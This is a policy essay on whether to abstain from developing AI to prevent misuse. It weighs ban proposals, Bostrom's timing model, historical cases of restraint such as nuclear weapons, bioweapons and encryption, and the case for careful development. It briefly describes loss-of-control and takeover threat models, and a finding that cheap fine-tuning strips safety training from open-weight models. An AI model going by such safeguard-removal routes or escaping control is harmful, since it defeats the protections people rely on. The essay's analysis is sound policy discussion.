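Most people who argue against developing AI today want to stop general-purpose systems beyond some level of capability. Tamlyn Hunt's article in Scientific American, published before GPT-5's release, called for a worldwide pause on new frontier models while people debated safety. Developers have since gone far past that level. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time" (*Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website).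 People could keep ChatGPT and self-driving cars under their proposal (*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the same site). They would also allow medical AI under oversight if it avoids "dangerous generality".

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Two of its researchers divide the proposal into two steps in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. A "Halt" is the decision to use it. A government that doubts the need for a Halt could still want an Off Switch as a precaution.

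The most widely supported proposal is narrower and would prohibit only superintelligence. Scientists and public figures called for this in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, as saying that it is a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

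The organisers describe the level of AI capability they want to prohibit in two ways. The statement refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin writes "most". A prohibition based on Hardin's definition would take effect earlier, perhaps much earlier, because models already beat most experts at some specialised tasks.

Kurzweil recommended abstaining from particular capabilities. Nielsen reports in *ASI existential risk* that biologists recently did something similar when they publicly gave up their work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. An AI company could likewise refuse to build a specialised tool for designing viruses. Leaving one ability out of a general-purpose model is harder, because skill at programming also helps with hacking.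 Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks, but its successor caught up within months.

### How far these cases rest on misuse

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against developing AI almost entirely on loss of control. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to control something much smarter than humanity, and that engineers might not get a second attempt if the first went wrong. On this view, a careful developer with no malicious customers would be as deadly as a careless one. The argument therefore doesn't depend on capabilities spreading to malicious actors, and its near-certainty of doom doesn't carry over to the risk of terrorists misusing AI. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, which criticises their book, also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are not mainly concerned with human misuse. Lawfare's review of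 the book lists three unsettled questions on which the thesis depends: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

Barnett and Scher name misuse as one of four dangers, alongside loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate the risk of misuse as high if governments leave companies largely alone, and low under a Halt. But they also rate it as low if the US government races ahead in a single national project, because such a project would limit proliferation. Their ratings therefore give no reason to choose a Halt over a national project on grounds of misuse alone. They prefer a Halt because they rate the national project as high-risk on the other three dangers.

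Hunt calls malicious human use the more likely danger in the near term, but he argues for a pause on the grounds that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The superintelligence statement cites several concerns, including national security and extinction. One signatory, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wants systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment means an AI having goals its developers did not intend. Keep The Future Human, by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, lists more powerful weapons for terrorists and rogue states among its reasons.

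Prohibiting only superintelligence would do little to prevent the misuse that is already possible. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, and neither is superintelligent. Being able to control AI systems would not be enough to prevent misuse either, because a system that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a malicious owner.

| Source | What to give up | For how long | Main reason |
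|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | The most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | No end stated | Destruction by small groups, accidents, replacement by machines |
| Kurzweil | Particular designs, such as machines that copy themselves in nature | No end stated | Accidents and misuse |
| Hunt, in Scientific American | New frontier models | Until a global debate on safety | Loss of control |
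| If Anyone Builds It | Advanced general-purpose AI | A long period | Loss of control |
| Barnett and Scher | Frontier AI | Until it is justifiably safe, possibly decades | Mainly loss of control |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Loss of control, misuse and others |

Nielsen comes closest to applying Joy's concern to AI, though he does not call for a ban. He thinks the debate about rogue AI distracts people from the power AI gives whoever uses it. Even perfectly obedient systems would make it easier to discover and build dangerous technologies.

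### The misuse argument, premise by premise

An argument for abstention that relies on misuse alone needs four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities would let small groups do irreparable harm.
2. Once somebody has developed these capabilities, nobody can contain them.
3. Defences will not keep up.
4. The benefits do not outweigh the harm, or people can get them in other ways.
5. Therefore nobody should develop these capabilities.

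One objection to the first premise is that no cheap, simple way to destroy humanity is known. Nielsen agrees, but answers that we have no guarantee that none exists, which is the vulnerable world hypothesis, and that AI might find one in years rather than centuries. Some people would have used one, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. The premise also does not require extinction, since a million deaths would be irreparable too. It applies much better to an engineered pathogen than to a hacking tool, because a company can usually rebuild a network. The laboratory trials had mixed results, so it is still uncertain how close AI has come to giving a small group such a pathogen.

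One objection to the second premise is that developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and keep the weights private. Nielsen replies that armed forces and open-source groups will set their own limits, and that the methods used to make a model safe also help people build unsafe ones. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight model far more helpful with pandemic agents. This is good evidence that safeguards on published models can be removed, but it does not show that a closed model must leak. If capabilities spread mainly because some companies publish their weights, a ban on publishing would be enough, and people could still develop the models. Supporters of abstention can answer that a ban would only delay the spread, because falling costs will eventually let others train an equivalent model themselves.

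Kurzweil used the history of computer viruses to argue against the third premise. People once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences improved, and he estimated that the damage was less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He expected an even stronger response to threats that could kill. But a strong response to a pathogen may come after the first release. Bengio adds in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an attacker can choose the weapon that is hardest to defend against, and names biological weapons as a prime candidate. Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defensive technology can solve this problem, because some weapons are much easier to make than to stop.

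For software, the premise is weaker, and not developing AI could backfire. In the simple model of a program with 20 flaws, defenders are worst off when both sides have mediocre tools. Stopping development at that stage would keep them there, while criminals could still use the models already published. But thousands of flaws that AI has already found still need repair, and a pause would give maintainers time to fix them before better hacking tools appeared. Which effect is larger depends on whether defenders are shorter of tools or of staff. Project Glasswing's results suggest they are shorter of staff, at least until AI can do more of the repairs.

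### The costs of abstaining

The fourth premise has provoked the most disagreement. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. Bengio would accept a delay, and suggests that people might "find the cure for cancer a bit later" in exchange for greater safety. Supporters of the superintelligence statement want controllable tools built for particular problems in health, energy and education, and they think the choice is less stark as a result.

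AlphaFold supports the case for exempting medical AI from restrictions, since it became useful in medicine with a small fraction of the computing that went into GPT-3. But specialised biological models could also help someone design a weapon, so the exemption might protect some of the systems that people worried about misuse would most want to restrict. A general-purpose system might also speed up many kinds of research at once, a benefit that separate tools could not fully replace.

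Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate what living people would lose. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would lead to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

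(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very slow safety progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress means a short wait is enough. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. This advice suits accidents better than misuse, because thieves might steal the extremely valuable system during the pause.

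The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation ignores future generations and what people actually want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a very long life, and he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. The model also treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, and few would accept those deaths so that the survivors could live long lives. Bostrom acknowledges in an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a complete judgement would have to include other important factors.

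People who give great weight to future generations usually favor delaying AI. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an EA Forum post, sets out their reasoning that later medicine and shorter lives are negligible harms compared with the value of preserving humanity's future. This justifies long delays if the danger is extinction. It gives less support to forgoing AI to prevent misuse, because humanity would survive most of the attacks that people fear.

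The comparison is closer for a disaster short of extinction. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-assisted medicine would prevent 5% of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in about 3.1 million more deaths, while a pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population would kill about 80 million people. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if it permanently lowers the chance of such a pandemic by at least four percentage points. Postponing the pandemic by a year would not be enough. Giving up one dangerous capability would sacrifice far less medicine than halting all frontier AI, so a much smaller reduction in risk could justify it.

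### Abstaining alone, together or for a time

A single developer that abstains may change very little. Yudkowsky argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. He also argues that if Google ended its AI research, the researchers would leave for rivals and other companies would buy the spare chips.

The effect of one developer abstaining depends on how many developers there are. Suppose again that each has an independent 5% chance per year of releasing a dangerous capability. If one of 20 developers drops out, the chance of at least one release in a year falls only from 64% to 62%. If one of three drops out, it falls from 14% to 10%. Abstaining has the most effect when only one developer could succeed, which was roughly how Joy saw the American decision on biological weapons.

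If only the leading developer stops, the capability is delayed only until the next developer reaches it. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, so abstention by every American company might delay a capability by about that long, or longer if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models. In the meantime, the United States would lose some of its lead in defensive tools as well as offensive ones. More's term for this, "unilateral disarmament", fits a contest between states better than it fits the threat from a lone terrorist, whom governments do not deter by owning the same weapon.

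Abstaining together would remove much of this disadvantage. Yudkowsky says a ban on superintelligence must apply everywhere, because a data centre in Iceland could produce it as easily as one in America. He proposes gathering the chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and he accepts that states might have to destroy a forbidden data centre if diplomacy failed. In an earlier essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, he ruled out exceptions for governments and militaries.

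Bengio says a successful treaty needs a common interest and a way to check compliance. All states share an interest in avoiding extinction, but their shared interest in preventing misuse depends on the kind of misuse. All governments would like to keep pathogens away from terrorists, but many also want hacking tools for their own spies. An agreement on biological capabilities therefore looks easier to reach than one on hacking.

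Abstention can also be temporary. Yudkowsky rejected a six-month pause as far too short because he thinks the problem of controlling AI might take much longer to solve. For reducing misuse, the length needed depends on which defenses people put in place during the pause. A few months might help hospitals install existing software fixes, while vaccines and a system for screening DNA orders could take years. A pause that ended on a fixed date, even if this work was unfinished, might only postpone the harm. The superintelligence statement avoids that problem by setting conditions instead of a date, but those conditions could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely.

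### What is left to abstain from

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro already have hacking abilities, and their weights are public. A ban on new models would not delete the existing copies. Users can also train these models further or connect them to better tools, so criminals could become more capable even if all frontier development stopped.

Some capabilities exist only in closed models, such as the ability of two OpenAI models to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. That ability already exists, but OpenAI can still withhold the models' weights, and its rivals can still decide not to build an equivalent.

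Bengio allows that researchers may already have discovered most of the principles needed for human-level AI. He still sees value in regulation, because reducing the probability of a catastrophe would be worthwhile even if nobody could eliminate the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban some research as well as large training runs, because they fear, as they write in *If Anyone Builds It*, that further breakthroughs could make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. If a discovery let someone train a dangerous model on a few ordinary chips, supervising large data centres would no longer be enough. But a research ban is the part of their programme closest to Joy's limits on knowledge, and it would restrict people who never intend to train a model.

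Choosing not to develop AI could probably still do more to prevent misuse in biology than in hacking. Criminals can already download a capable hacking model, but no trial has yet shown that a public model can reliably guide a novice through the laboratory work of making a dangerous pathogen. If that ability does not yet exist, developers can still choose not to create it. They would have to decide before anyone could be sure how dangerous it was, and they might have to give up some useful medical research.

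## What past attempts to hold back dangerous technologies show

Governments and scientists have tried several times to stop a dangerous technology from spreading or from being developed at all. The results are evidence about two opposing claims: that nobody can stop a capability from spreading once it exists, and that people can agree not to develop one and keep their word.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, U.S. President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). By 1975, only seven countries had tested a nuclear device or secretly built one. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*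 (2026). North Korea is the only country to have joined them in the past 25 years (Belfer Center, *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security*, 2025).

Kennedy had added the condition "unless we are successful", and governments then worked hard to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, an American committee unanimously concluded that the United States should try to prevent any further spread, even to its friends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed and now has more than 190 members. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* suggests that the fear of nuclear spread was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to create the controls that kept the number of nuclear-armed countries down.

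Most of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons came from countries not trying to build them. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. More than half of the countries that launched a programme acquired weapons, so the controls were far from impenetrable. But 14 of the 31 never launched a programme, and most of the world's countries never explored one.

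The United States reduced demand for nuclear weapons by promising to defend its allies and threatening to withdraw that protection if they sought a bomb. It also worked with the Soviet Union, which had as much to lose from new nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. None of these offers would mean much to a terrorist group.

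### Why bomb material mattered more than bomb designs

The shortage of fissile material (highly enriched uranium and plutonium) has kept terrorists from building a nuclear bomb. The Belfer Center reports that basic instructions for a crude bomb are already widespread, so governments concentrate on the ingredients. More than half of the countries that once had weapons-usable material have got rid of it.

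Producing the nuclear material is also the expensive part of building a bomb. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 84% of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs.

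Large plants are also hard to hide. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* quotes the political scientist Vipin Narang, who considers South Africa the only country to have built a bomb by hiding its programme from hostile great powers. Other countries built theirs more openly or with the tolerance of a friendly great power.

The worst known failure of these controls began with stolen designs. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan left his job at a Dutch company in December 1975 with contacts at nearly 100 suppliers and copied blueprints for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Dutch intelligence had been watching him, but American officials who wanted to see what he would do next twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s.

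Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It agreed to provide Libya with 10,000 advanced centrifuges, which would have needed about a million parts, and Libya also received plans for a weapon. In October 2003, American and Italian authorities secretly removed centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) recounts that much of Libya's equipment had barely been unpacked. Iran made far more use of what it bought and has since developed at least 10 models of centrifuge.

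Khan's career is evidence that secret knowledge leaks even under close watch, but also that a leak does not always transfer the capability. Even with a state's resources and a well-placed thief, Pakistan needed about ten years to get from the blueprints to enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Libya paid at least $100 million and got nothing usable. Stolen AI model weights are different, because the thief has a working copy as soon as they load the weights onto suitable hardware.

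The nuclear record may get worse. The Belfer Center's task force thinks three to five more countries could plausibly seek nuclear weapons in the next decade, as alliances weaken and new manufacturing methods make the weapons easier to build. In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document.

### Biological weapons

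Biological weapons are a harder test for abstention, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory and needs no rare material. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, the decision Joy took as his model. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, but included no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and a network of almost 50 institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of civilian bodies such as the agriculture ministry and Biopreparat, a drug-making organisation. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. According to a National Defense University paper, even Biopreparat's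 managers did not know how the leadership made its decisions.

The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own, and may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent more than a decade on a history of the Soviet programme, found that Soviet officials seem to have expanded anthrax production because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The United States had encouraged that mistake in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme, according to Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Inspections might therefore have helped both by exposing Soviet cheating and by giving the Soviets a reason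 to trust that the Americans had stopped.

The ban gave governments that had little use for these weapons a reason to go without them, and it made open programmes and open sales unacceptable. But it could not stop a powerful state that wanted to cheat.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s, although no treaty or inspector stopped it from trying. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* calls its programme the most extensive by any non-state group yet uncovered. The failures did not deter the cult. Its chemical weapons did work, and in June 1994 it killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto with sarin, a nerve agent, nine months before the Tokyo subway attack. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that an earlier attempt to kill the leader of a rival sect failed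 when the sprayer broke and contaminated the attackers.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study based on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. He thinks the difference between Aum's chemical and biological programmes lay in practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel". The comparison is unusually clean because both programmes had the same people, money and intentions, though it covers only one group. In Aum's case, then, biological weapons failed to spread because of a technical difficulty that no one had deliberately created.

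### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide from surveillance. They generally let companies export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which have about a trillion (2^40) possible values. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as long to find. A 40-bit key soon offered little protection. In January 1997 the graduate student Ian Goldberg found one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

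Encryption software got past US export controls from the start. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies quickly appeared abroad. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Export rules covered software but not books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code in a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

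The government also tried to shape encryption at home. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies kept copies of the keys. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip also sold poorly. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

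The US government had been trying to restrict strong encryption, which required no physical ingredient. Any competent programmer could write it, and anyone could copy it undetected. Banks and online shops needed it too, so the restrictions had powerful opponents. For years, the restrictions led American companies to sell foreign customers browsers with weak encryption. This mostly hurt ordinary users, because a criminal who cared about secrecy could download PGP, a strong encryption program. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys that the old export rules had required.

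### Mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, so immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the predators and viruses that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and supported the warning with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought nobody would be able to build such an organism for at least a decade. They recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria without compelling evidence of safety, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

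Scientists and officials met to discuss the warning in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The main disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make larger mirror molecules much easier to produce, but it would also be a step towards a mirror organism. Some researchers want to stop before building one, while others think this would be an unnecessary loss to medicine.

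Scientists' decision not to build mirror bacteria has good prospects of holding. Few laboratories could make progress, no product depends on the living organism, and the people giving up the work are the ones who know how to pursue it. But nobody expected to be able to build a mirror bacterium by now, so the lack of one is no evidence that the restraint works. The restraint will be tested if the work becomes cheap enough for a laboratory that disagrees with it to attempt.

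### Profitable technologies that people held back

Weapons might be a special case, because many governments did not want them very much. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others.

Jeffrey Heninger investigated three such cases, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises:

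- **Geoengineering.** Reflecting some sunlight back into space might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in reduced global warming, at a thousandth of that cost. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments it would need.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety regulation in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines already had approval.

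Strong disapproval did much to hold back all three. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have lost its standing among doctors as well as its licence. Regulators had their own reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. Limits on use also slowed development. Engineers built few reactors and learned little about building them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive and demand fell further.

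Disapproval can also fade quickly. For a long time, scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts itself raises the biggest doubt about these cases, which is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technologies. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but the manufacturers might not have sold any more doses, whereas AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create. Disapproval also restrains those with a reputation to protect, so it might stop a large company from training a model but not affect a terrorist who has downloaded one.

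Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, draws a bolder conclusion in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people make real choices about technology and that economic pressure is weaker than many assume. She points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, although these might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement binds them all. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Her examples are good evidence that profitable technologies don't always arrive as soon as they can. But many of them are delays, and a 30-year delay is weak evidence that people can abstain from a technology forever.

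### What made restraint work

Five conditions explain much of the difference between these cases. Restraint is easier when the technology needs a scarce physical input, when outsiders can see people working on it, when few actors are able to develop it, when few of those actors want it badly, and when its cost does not fall. The scores below are rough judgements. Training a frontier AI model and copying a published one have separate scores because they differ so much.

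| Technology | Scarce input | Visible | Few capable actors | Weak demand | Cost stays high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | In most countries | Mostly | Nine states |
| Biological weapons (states) | No | No | No | In many countries | No | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Biological weapons (terrorists) | Partly | No | Yes, so far | Mostly | No | Few attempts, mostly failures |
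| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No | No | Controls largely abandoned by 2000 |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Partly | Yes, so far | Yes | No | Too early to tell |
| Training a frontier AI model | Yes, chips | Partly | Yes | No | No, for a fixed capability | Undecided |
| Copying an open-weight model | No | No | No | No | No | Spreads freely |

Copying an open-weight model has the same scores as encryption, the clearest failure in the table. Restricting AI after publication would therefore repeat an approach that has already gone badly once, with files that are even easier to use. Training scores much better, although demand for it is far stronger than it was for nuclear weapons and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. History therefore supports limiting who may train or publish dangerous models more than it supports trying to recall them afterwards.

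The most serious weakness in the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI may be the difference in demand. Most governments decided they were safer without nuclear weapons, and in return they received protection and help with nuclear power. It is hard to think of a comparable offer that would persuade a company or a country to give up a general-purpose technology worth trillions of dollars. They would lose much less by giving up a narrow capability, such as the design of pathogens.

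### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the nuclear non-proliferation system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient that nobody can get elsewhere. They say AI has no such ingredient. They also think AI is too widely useful to treat as a weapon, and that its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

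That last difference matters more for rivalry between states than for misuse. A criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the job, so for misuse the capability has a threshold, much as a bomb does.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors know what to look for. An AI model that helps to find new drugs might also help to make a nerve agent, without any separate component that would reveal the second use. Governments also do not control the AI industry. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two.

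But Klyman and Piliero accept that computing power can be controlled, because training an advanced model takes specialised chips that only a few countries can make. Supporters of controls on computing go further and consider chips a bottleneck comparable to fissile material. By some measures, the supply of chips is more concentrated. Many countries mine uranium and several can enrich it, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

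Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The smuggling is the weakest of these objections, because nuclear controls also failed to stop a lot of smuggling. A. Q. Khan's network moved centrifuge parts through ordinary container ports for years, yet the number of nuclear states grew by only one. Smuggling matters only if it is large enough to supply a whole programme, which for a frontier model means a great many chips in one place.

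Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, like the uranium in Toner's imaginary bombs that need less and less of it. Chip controls that keep a capability out of reach this year may not do so in three years. After the release of the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek, Pan and Cheng (2025) concluded in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that a system modelled on nuclear inspections was no longer sufficient. They would tax developers according to how much their models add to the risk of weapons of mass destruction.

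Horowitz and Kahn allow that export controls can buy time before competitors catch up. Chips are therefore a real bottleneck for the newest capabilities and a temporary one for each of them, which makes them useful to anyone who wants delay. They are much less useful to anyone who wants a capability never to spread. (How well chip controls work in practice depends on enforcement.)

### Which cases people notice

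Famous cases are a biased sample because failures of restraint are easier to notice than successes. A failure leaves engineers, customers and victims who can describe what happened, while restraint that succeeds early enough leaves no product and often no record that anyone considered building one. Suppose half of 20 attempts at restraint succeeded, but historians noticed nine of the ten failures and only three of the ten successes. Restraint would appear to have failed 75% of the time. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 more possible cases that the group has not investigated, including genetic engineering of humans and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

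The bias can also make restraint look more successful than it was. AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted, so we cannot tell from its collection how often resistance works. Some of those technologies may have been less attractive than they seemed, in which case forgoing them took little restraint. Failures can also be kept secret. In 1985, a historian would probably have said that the Biological Weapons Convention had held for more than a decade, while thousands of Soviet scientists were working on the weapons it banned.

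## The argument for developing AI carefully

Demand for frontier AI is so strong that many people who worry about misuse expect somebody to build it whatever they do. Some conclude that careful people should be among the builders. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this reasoning led to the founding of Anthropic.

### Whether to build AI, and how

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice because he thinks builders and governments can change the odds of disaster. For him, the question is therefore "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". For example, whether a criminal can use a model to carry out a cyberattack depends on which safeguards the developer adds and how it tests them.

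The argument starts from the premise that several developers can build powerful AI and some will do so even if careful developers don't. How dangerous that AI is depends on how it is built. A careful developer at the frontier can discover dangers before others do, give defenders early access, and influence the industry's rules and habits. Careful developers should therefore take part.

Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on other companies a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

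Amodei runs a company that makes money by building AI, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who is outside the industry, has raised a version of it. In Grace's paraphrase, he warned that criticising AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, and "the reckless ones will get there first". He had the same worry about countries, since efforts to slow AI might mainly slow the United States.

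Alexander's version supports a weaker conclusion than Amodei's. It is a reason not to drive careful developers out of the field, but it doesn't show that another company should enter it.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People defend many trades this way. Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, made a similar argument for selling arms to oppressive regimes, according to Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*.

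The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Glover, 1975/2003). In his main example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover notes that a contract killer could say the same. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from him, but it is hard to refute if only consequences matter.

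Glover separates harms that depend on a sharp threshold from harms that are a matter of degree. An election has a sharp threshold, so an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. But suppose 100 bandits each steal one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers end up just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, even though nobody could detect his share.

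Publishing a dangerous model adds little harm if an equally capable one is already public. Speeding up the race is different, because each company's small contribution adds to the total harm. If ten companies each brought a hacking capability forward by three weeks, hospitals would lose about seven months in which to repair their systems, though each company could say that three weeks hardly mattered.

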